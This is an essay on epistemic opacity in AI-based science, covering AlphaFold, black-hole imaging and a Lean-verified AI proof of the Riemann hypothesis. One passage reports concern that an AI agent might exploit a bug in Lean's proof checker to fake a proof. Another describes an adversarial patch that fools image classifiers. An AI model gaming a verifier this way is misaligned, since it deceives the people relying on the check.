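Most of the debate starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether to believe the outcome. This opacity may be temporary, as when a student has yet to learn how a spectrometer works. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. Humphreys was thinking of simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

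He left open which elements are relevant, because that depends on the process. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed treating the process as a justification, an argument that leads from premises to a result, with its steps as the relevant elements. A person can fail to know these steps in two ways. A computer may produce and discard them so quickly that nobody has access to them. Or somebody may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, because checking every line would take longer than a human life.

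What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Durán and Formanek mention the half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who understands half-adders can accept its output without tracing the current through it. A program that only prints a greeting is therefore not opaque at all to a person who knows the hardware well. Humphreys's definition allows any relevant fact about the machine to count as hidden, but Durán and Formanek count something as hidden only if the argument for the result relies on it.

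Both definitions are relative to a person. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" if, for example, a bank's customer cannot learn why a computer refused a loan but the bank could find out. Boge and Paul Grünke call a process "fundamentally opaque" if nobody can know every relevant element. Scientists have long worked with instruments that only some of their colleagues understand, since they can ask those colleagues, so the dispute is about steps that are opaque to everyone.

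A neural network can represent its subject in ways people do not understand, which is usually not a problem with simulations. The people who write a climate simulation choose its equations and know what its main variables represent, such as the temperature at a certain height, even though they cannot follow the whole calculation. A network's internal quantities come from training instead. Humphreys later called this problem *representational opacity*, as Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In psychiatry, for example, researchers typically choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can construct its own features from the raw image, and these may not match any concept psychiatrists have.

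One consequence is an error known as a shortcut. A network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer may score well by using non-medical information in the images, such as a hospital's label. Researchers have trouble anticipating this error if they cannot tell what information the network uses. Ratti still thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about people losing control of science, because scientists keep control over other important parts of the work.

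### Who can answer for the result

Shortcuts that nobody anticipated are a problem for trust between scientists, which Hardwig thought essential to collaborative research. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI systems do not fit the accepted account of that trust. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Groups produce much of today's scientific knowledge, and their members often lack the expertise to check one another's work.
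2. Such dependence is acceptable only if the members can trust one another, in a demanding sense. A climber relies on a rope, and the rope may disappoint her, but only a person can betray her. Scientists need colleagues who are honest and careful and who can answer for their choices. They also need grounds for this trust, which peer review and proper records help to supply.
3. Instruments fit into this picture because somebody understands each one and can answer for it. A biologist who cannot explain her microscope trusts the people who designed it.
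4. No such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system. Its developers cannot fully grasp how it reaches its outputs, and the system cannot take responsibility for anything.
5. Scientists who use these systems therefore depend on something that nobody can fully answer for, and the accepted account of trust does not cover their situation.

Koskinen's conclusion is about a theory of science. She does not say that results obtained with AI are false, or that scientists should stop using it, but she thinks the absence of such a person matters in practice. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. A developer asked whether a classifier has other weaknesses like this could report the tests already done, but could not rule out other weaknesses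 by explaining how the classifier works.

Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form a single "extended" agent, with the scientist accountable for both. Some philosophers who accept extended agents say the human must be able to monitor the instrument, which an opaque system prevents. Others drop this requirement, but then the scientist is accountable for something she can't oversee.

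In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Uwe Peters (2024) objects to the fourth premise by distinguishing two meanings of taking responsibility for a system. It could require fully understanding how the system works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Peters thinks the first meaning is far too strong. Parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does without understanding the processes in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully know what goes on in their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not be responsible even for their own judgements.

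Koskinen replied that scientists can publicly provide what others need to evaluate a conclusion, whatever happened in their heads, and that after-the-fact analyses of an AI system's output do not provide this. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to amyloid plaques (protein deposits), describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Peters argues that if this is enough, an opaque system could in principle come with the same things: a highlighted region of the scan, an account of its training and a measured accuracy. If others would also need to know what really went on in her mind, then no scientist meets the standard.

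Peters is right that full transparency is too much to ask. His comparison works best when a second radiologist can look at the highlighted region and see the plaques for herself. If a network detects the disease from a pattern that no radiologist recognises, the highlighting shows her where the pattern is but not why it indicates Alzheimer's, so she can judge the result only by the network's track record. Peters asks for more than a good track record, including explanations that are faithful enough to what the model does. He suggests that trust in AI-based research may come in degrees.

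Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, thinks that a track record can be enough. Scientists who depend on an opaque system need to know that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and they need trustworthy researchers to have tested it properly. They don't need anyone to understand everything it learned in training. This keeps Koskinen's accountable person, who now answers for the evaluation of the system instead. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold 2, which did very well in the 2020 round of the CASP trial.

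### AlphaFold 2

The teams in CASP receive only the proteins' amino-acid sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the structures that laboratories have measured. One of the main scores runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many amino acids the prediction places close to their measured positions. Researchers regard a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. Predictions rarely scored that high until 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of its targets.

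The secrecy matters because the developers could not adjust their system to fit the answers. It also matters that the people who judged the predictions had not made them. These assessors had to choose the proteins fairly, measure the errors correctly and report them honestly. They could do this without understanding the network, and other scientists can hold them to account for all of it.

A biologist can't be sure of one protein's predicted structure just because AlphaFold 2 is accurate on average, so the program also gives each amino acid a confidence score, called pLDDT. This score estimates how well the predicted structure immediately around the amino acid would agree with an experiment. Biologists usually treat a score above 90 as very reliable and disregard the predicted shape of regions below 50, many of which have no fixed shape in reality. A separate score, the predicted aligned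 error, estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another. If a protein consists of two rigid pieces joined by a flexible thread, every amino acid in both pieces may have a pLDDT above 90 even though the predicted arrangement of the pieces means very little. A biologist who looked only at pLDDT could easily be misled. Agarwal and McShan discuss the subtleties of using both scores for proteins that are not rigid and compact in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*.

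These scores are also predictions and can be wrong. Structural biologists have found side chains pointing the wrong way on amino acids that scored above 90. Some regions with high scores have no fixed shape until they bind to another molecule. Tom Terwilliger's team compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data and found that many matched very closely, but some with very high confidence were distorted or had parts in the wrong orientation. The same sequence can also form more than one crystal structure. In Berkeley Lab's report on this work, Terwilliger warns that the models leave out parts of a protein's surroundings. The lab describes the predictions as useful hypotheses that experiments should confirm.

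Crystallographers often use AlphaFold in this way. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but reconstructing the molecule also requires information that the experiment loses. A roughly correct model can supply a first estimate of that information. Crystallographers remove the low-confidence regions from AlphaFold's prediction, use the rest as a starting model and correct it until it fits the measurements. Because a starting model can bias the result, they also set aside a small part of the data and check the finished structure against it. The opaque step then does little harm, since a badly wrong prediction will usually fail to fit.

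Evidence of reliability applies only to the version that people tested. AlphaFold 3 takes on the harder task of predicting how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral argues that its predictions do not deserve the trust that AlphaFold 2 earned, because independent analyses show that it tends to reproduce structures from its training data. A system that does this will appear more accurate when the test cases closely resemble its training examples.

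### Knowledge without understanding

If biologists can rely on an untested AlphaFold prediction, it seems natural to say that they know the protein's structure. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out that this conflicts with two other claims many people would accept. One is that a prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it could be derived from established scientific principles. The other is that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper rejects the second claim, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual.

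Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose rules for using AI in research that would still apply if AI came to outperform human scientists. In a short passage on Ortmann's argument, they grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge. But they hold that science also aims at understanding, which a community has only if its members can explain claims, challenge them and pass on the ability to do both. A physicist can rely on a colleague's understanding without leaving a gap in the community's, because others can question the colleague. An AI system's output does leave a gap if no human understands it.

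Heidari and Mohseni would still let people use such a result. They propose that it enter the scientific record as verified but not yet understood, and that explaining it become a priority for later research. One practical reason they give for explaining it is that a community that understands a result can anticipate failures and find their causes, including failures of the AI system itself.

This argument does not show that any AlphaFold prediction is wrong or that biologists should hesitate to use AlphaFold. An X-ray structure doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does either. But crystallographers can explain why their measurements support one structure over another, which helps them decide which details to doubt. With AlphaFold, they have confidence scores and a record of tests instead. The lack of such an explanation matters little for a protein similar to those in the tests, but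 much more for an unusual one.

### Testing the output, the link or the process

Duede looks for the justification outside the network. In his knot example, the mathematicians proved their theorem without using the network that had suggested it. The same can happen in an empirical science. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network on more than 131,000 pairs of earthquakes and aftershocks. It predicted the locations of aftershocks much better than a standard measure of stress in the rock. The team then found that its predictions closely followed a few other known measures of stress. The following year Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a formula with two adjustable parameters did about as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. Geologists can test the simple formula against new earthquakes, so their case for it does not depend on the network.

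The best objection is that nobody will test most outputs separately. Laboratories cannot measure 200 million protein structures, and a network that only repeated what they had measured would be of little use. If biologists followed Mizrahi, who would keep black boxes out of justification, they would have to treat nearly all of those structures as suggestions. Independent tests also miss some errors. If a network picks 100 promising antibiotics from a million molecules, laboratory tests will show which of the 100 work but not which of the rejected molecules would have worked. Duede has argued elsewhere that scientists can be entitled to rely on networks directly, but that their grounds are of a new kind. They differ from the grounds for trusting an expert and from those for trusting an instrument, which usually include a theory of how the instrument works.

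In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that a model's complexity and opacity do not in themselves prevent people from using it to understand a phenomenon. The obstacle is what she calls *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She contrasts two image classifiers. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. The other network was trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and the researchers who trained it suggested that hormones before birth explained its success. There was little independent evidence for that link, and the network might have been responding to grooming or to the choice of photograph.

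Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. If it means something weak, such as having a better idea of which features go together, an opaque network can provide it. If it means being able to explain why the phenomenon occurs, evidence for the link is not enough, because people also have to know what the network has learned about the phenomenon. This seems right. The evidence about moles gives a dermatologist a reason to take the network seriously, but if the network recognises a cancer she would have missed, the evidence doesn't show her how it did so. Sullivan's idea is still useful as a guide to reliability, since a lack of evidence for the link is a good reason to suspect a shortcut.

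Durán and Formanek's own position, *computational reliabilism*, concerns the process that produces the result. People have justification for believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if they cannot follow each step. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is such a process:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification shows that the program solves the intended equations correctly. Validation shows that its results agree with measurements.
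- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether different models give the same result. For example, one group compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas and modelled movement between them.
- *A history of successes and failures* with similar simulations.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak by itself.

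Each source needs support in turn. A simulation may need a random starting arrangement, and nobody should trust its results if the program that generates the arrangement does not produce random numbers. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. Koskinen accepts that they describe scientific practice well, but objects that they leave out who is responsible for the result.

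A more troublesome objection is that no system has a single degree of reliability. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the result of comparing doctors with an AI system may depend on the level at which they are compared. A system might diagnose a disease more accurately than doctors across all patients but less accurately in children. The overall figure is then the wrong one for a doctor diagnosing a child, and there will always be some narrower group that nobody has tested. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines reliability as a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. That is a better definition, but someone still has to determine the range, which usually takes knowledge of the subject.

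A highly accurate network can also be fragile, as the toaster patch showed. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) connects this fragility with *safety*, which many philosophers consider a condition of knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. If a trivial change to an image would have reversed a network's diagnosis, a doctor who believes the diagnosis may be right partly by luck.

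### Imaging a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one telescope the size of the Earth, uses both opaque simulations and machine learning. Each pair of telescopes supplies a small sample of information about the black hole being observed, and there are so few pairs that many different images would fit the data. Astronomers choose among these images with algorithms that add assumptions, for example that the image should be fairly smooth. They then have to make sure that the picture shows the black hole and not just the assumptions.

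The astronomers used several imaging methods and compared the results. For M87\*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, every method produced a ring. The bright spots on the ring changed with the method and its settings, so the astronomers did not trust them. For Sagittarius A\*, at the centre of our own galaxy, the images fell into four groups, three of which showed a ring. Overall, the results strongly favoured a ring.

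Astronomers make those images without simulations, but need simulations to work out what the images mean physically. The simulations calculate the movement of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole, and astronomers compare the results with observations. For Sagittarius A\*, they used eleven observed properties, including its size, brightness and variation over time. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven, though two matched the other nine when astronomers excluded both measures of variability. Six less conventional simulations at first matched all eleven, but in longer runs each failed to match at least one.

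Astronomers wrote the equations in these simulations but still cannot tell what is wrong. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be mistaken, or the numerical method may have introduced an error. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because users cannot identify which features account for their successes and failures. This seems worse than a calculation that is merely too long to follow, because the astronomers know that something has failed but not what to repair. The problem doesn't affect simulations of M87\* in the same way, because a clear class of those simulations reproduces the observations.

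Machine learning could help astronomers work through a backlog of black hole data. The first image of the black hole M87\*, published in 2019, used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. Some proposed methods use neural networks to do the same work as established methods, but faster. Astronomers can compare the results of both on the same data, so Doboszewski and Elder see little need to understand how the network works internally.

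They are more cautious about PRIMO, a method that has produced a much sharper image of M87\*. PRIMO does not currently use a deep neural network, so its procedure is easier to follow. It learned from 30,720 simulated images how coarse and fine details go together, and it uses those relationships to fill the gaps in the real data. It passed several tests. For example, after training on simulations of a black hole with one rate of spin, it could still reconstruct images with other rates. But it also adds detail from the simulations that is finer than the telescopes can resolve, and no other method can yet confirm that detail. PRIMO also assumed a value for the black hole's mass that came partly from the earlier analysis of the same data, so agreement with the earlier image is weaker evidence than it appears. In Sullivan's terms, the link between the added detail and the real black hole is uncertain.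 For Sagittarius A\*, where no simulation fits, a method trained on simulations could reproduce their errors.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that any such algorithm needs varied training data and a continuing effort to track its biases. Astronomers can then test it against established results in domains they have already explored. In a new domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

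Two other cases from astronomy show why these conditions matter. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and a team used them to train a network that searched the whole archive. The network reported 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third were not confirmed, so the network was not reliable enough to use alone, but the scientists could check its reports because they could recognise a trail by eye. In cosmology, researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains, with errors of around 10%. The network failed when they gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations. Testing it only on the first set would not have revealed this, and nobody could tell which set, if either, resembled the real universe in the features the network used.

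### When an opaque step is harmless

An opaque step does not weaken a result if people have confirmed that particular result without relying on that step. The knot theorem meets this condition because it has been proved, and so does a crystal structure that fits its own X-ray data.

If nobody has confirmed the particular result, people can still rely on it under these conditions:

- the same version of the system has done well on cases like this one, in the respects that affect its errors;
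- the developers could not have fitted the system to the answers, and the people who ran the tests can answer for them;
- the claim is no more detailed than the tests support;
- small, irrelevant changes to the input would not change the output.

An opaque step is harmful when these conditions fail and nothing else makes up for it. This happens most easily in a new domain, where there are no established results for comparison. It can also happen when the check shares data or assumptions with the system, because both may then be wrong in the same way. Opacity is a more direct obstacle when the aim is to explain something, because even a reliable network may give people correct answers without the reasons for them.

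The same system can meet the conditions for one use and not for another. A biologist who wants to know the general shape of a compact protein can usually rely on a high-confidence prediction from AlphaFold 2. She should not rely on it to tell her whether changing a single amino acid would make the protein unstable, because AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape for the altered protein even when the real one would not hold that shape.

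## Proofs that a computer has checked and no person understands

Mathematicians can confirm a proof by examining it, even if an AI system found it by a route that nobody can follow, whereas biologists need a laboratory to confirm a predicted protein structure. In November 2026, an AI system found a proof that solved the most famous open problem in mathematics. Specialists declared full confidence in the proof within a day, although none of them could explain why it worked.

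### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than one, whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, succeeds because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this answer with one multiplication, without knowing how many other numbers the finder tried.

The gap widens as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method lets existing computers recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts expect the answer to be no, which would make some gaps of this kind unavoidable.

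Finding a proof means choosing among an enormous number of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere, while checking it means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Checking is still hard when the author leaves out steps that experts are supposed to fill in. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof.

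A formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in a guest post (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). It has so many steps that a computer normally checks it. Writing one used to be extremely laborious. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, took eleven days to produce a formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long.

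### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro h.right
  exact h.left
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the theorem states that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. Lean handles it as follows:

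1. The top line gives the statement. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, *p* and *q*, and an assumption, *h*, that both hold. The goal, `q ∧ p`, comes after the last single colon.
2. The next line starts the proof. `And.intro` is a rule that combines a proof of one proposition with a proof of another into a proof of both. `h.right` is the second half of the assumption, which proves *q*. Only *p* is left to prove, so Lean makes *p* the new goal.
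3. `h.left` is the first half of the assumption. It proves *p*, and no goal remains.
4. Lean assembles these instructions into one expression, `And.intro h.right h.left`. This expression is the actual proof.
5. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out what the expression proves. `h.right` proves *q* and `h.left` proves *p*, so the rule gives `q ∧ p`. This matches the statement, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had put the halves in the other order, the result would have been `p ∧ q`, and Lean would have rejected it.

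A longer proof works the same way, except that it can also use theorems the kernel has already accepted. Most of these theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines.

The kernel checks only the finished expression, so nobody has to trust whatever produced it, whether a mathematician wrote the instructions or a language model generated them after a million failed attempts. But a file that runs without errors can still mislead a reader. *The Math Is Haunted*, a tutorial by Dan Abramov (2025), shows that Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof of any goal. Authors use it as a placeholder for unfinished work. Lean keeps track of it, so a careful reader uses Lean to list every unproved assumption behind a theorem.

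People do have to trust the kernel, and it can contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in similar programs. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

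The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Separately written programs can still share bugs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That formal proof assumes only that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

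### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

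These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard smooth estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

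On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his announcement. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for a different number system, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and Alpöge said the new argument descends from one of those proofs. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

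Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib, and no paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. Alpöge said at first that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had padded the document because he found big numbers funny. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

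### How mathematicians certified the proof in a day

The statement that a computer has checked a proof can mean several things. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the one people meant?
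2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Volunteers answered all four by 21 November, and published their reasons in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined. In ordinary language, it states that for every complex number *s*, if *ζ*(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns it a value.

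Compiling the code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published detailed records showing that all 175,187 files in the Riemann code compiled without an error (Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

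A theorem in this much code could have the right name but the wrong content, for instance if one line had changed a key definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found that they were the same. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof's Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the proof relied on only the three standard assumptions, or axioms, that Lean users normally accept. Neither the proof nor anything it depended on used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

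To test validity, people exported the proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes. This file contains only data, so any malicious instructions in the original code could not affect the programs that read it. By the evening of 20 November Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's own kernel | Every compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
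| nanoda, written separately in the language Rust | The exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, Breitner's verified checker | The exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes, using 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another separately written checker | Every compiled file | Accepted all 175,187, after five needed a higher limit on the number of steps |

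Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. The newer version of con-leche handled the proof without difficulty. Lean's own kernel was still processing the exported file when Sutherland recorded these results, but the communities' statement the next day listed the kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

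Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the same company that produced the proof. He published the files and instructions, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks. If people had to trust the agent's results instead, its connection to the company would be a weakness.

### What people still had to judge

The kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean compiles without complaint: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> is not equal to *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it in Lean. But a mistake that makes a statement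 too easy to prove could lead to a valid proof of something uninteresting.

This judgement was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement is short and uses definitions that many people have examined. Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked them. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the computer had accepted the proof. That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably make such a theorem false, but it isn't the certainty people associate with a computer-checked proof.

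Readers can also misjudge which statement the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw the code could easily have assumed it did.

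A written proof and a formal one may differ even when both reach the same theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluids did not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but once somebody writes one, the checks on the Lean code will not show that the written proof is right.

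People therefore have less to do, but they still have to do what a computer can't. According to Anthropic, when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof rely on others, much as Hardwig's physicists did. But the authority is narrow. It consists of a short statement, a few axioms and some checkers that anyone may inspect and run, and nobody has to judge whether Claude or Alpöge is reliable.

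### Turning the code into an explanation

On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He uses *digestion* to mean the work a community does to understand a correct proof and build on it. The result on the Euler equations for fluids had a proof people could read. A similar result on the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear strategy but needed better writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was the least digested because it existed only in Lean.

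Anyone can open any step of the Lean code and see exactly what it follows from, so in that respect the code is an exceptionally complete record. But it is far too long for anyone to survey, which is one of the two kinds of opacity that Durán and Formanek described in simulations. It also leaves out the search that led to the finished argument.

Volunteers began by making the code shorter. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026) reports that hundreds of people joined an online forum to analyse the proof, mostly with the help of AI. They moved it to a newer version of Lean and removed redundant passages, including some that Buzzard described as long and useless detours. An entrepreneur in San Francisco organised more than 100 people, who used groups of AI agents to remove about half a million lines. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a version with 300,000 lines, a reduction of more than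 98%. Buzzard took this as a reminder that companies have an unfair advantage, because their staff can use stronger models and far more computing power.

A formal proof of 300,000 lines is no longer extraordinarily long, since the one for the Kepler conjecture is longer. But mathematicians understood Hales's argument for the Kepler conjecture before they formalised it, whereas here they have to work backwards from the code to the ideas. Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (The Register, quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

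Mathematicians do have some idea of what the proof uses. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep connections between number theory and other fields. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said that it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields involved using an automatic analysis and reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and warns readers about the method, so this is weak evidence. A list of the mathematics used also doesn't explain the proof, because it leaves out why the parts work together.

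Alpöge has said that he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and that he expects others to simplify it a great deal. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

### A short answer can also need explaining

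People can fail to understand a result that fits on a page, as well as one whose proof takes a lot of code. One example is the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, which an AI system found in July 2026.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, one map takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*<sup>2</sup>, *y*), and another polynomial map undoes it by taking (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*<sup>2</sup>, *v*). A map can be undone in the immediate neighbourhood of a point if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, is not zero there. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, a single polynomial map can undo it everywhere.

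To check a counterexample, a person calculates the determinant and confirms that it is a nonzero constant, then puts two different points into the map and confirms that both give the same output. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. This is more work than multiplying 83 by 97, but it is the same kind of check, and it doesn't require Lean or trust in anyone.

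*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) credits the discovery of the counterexample to Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. The counterexample disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions, and the news came out on Twitter instead of in a journal. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week. Weinreich agrees that people can easily verify the counterexample by hand, but notes that seeing where it came from is much harder. Tao published a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog.

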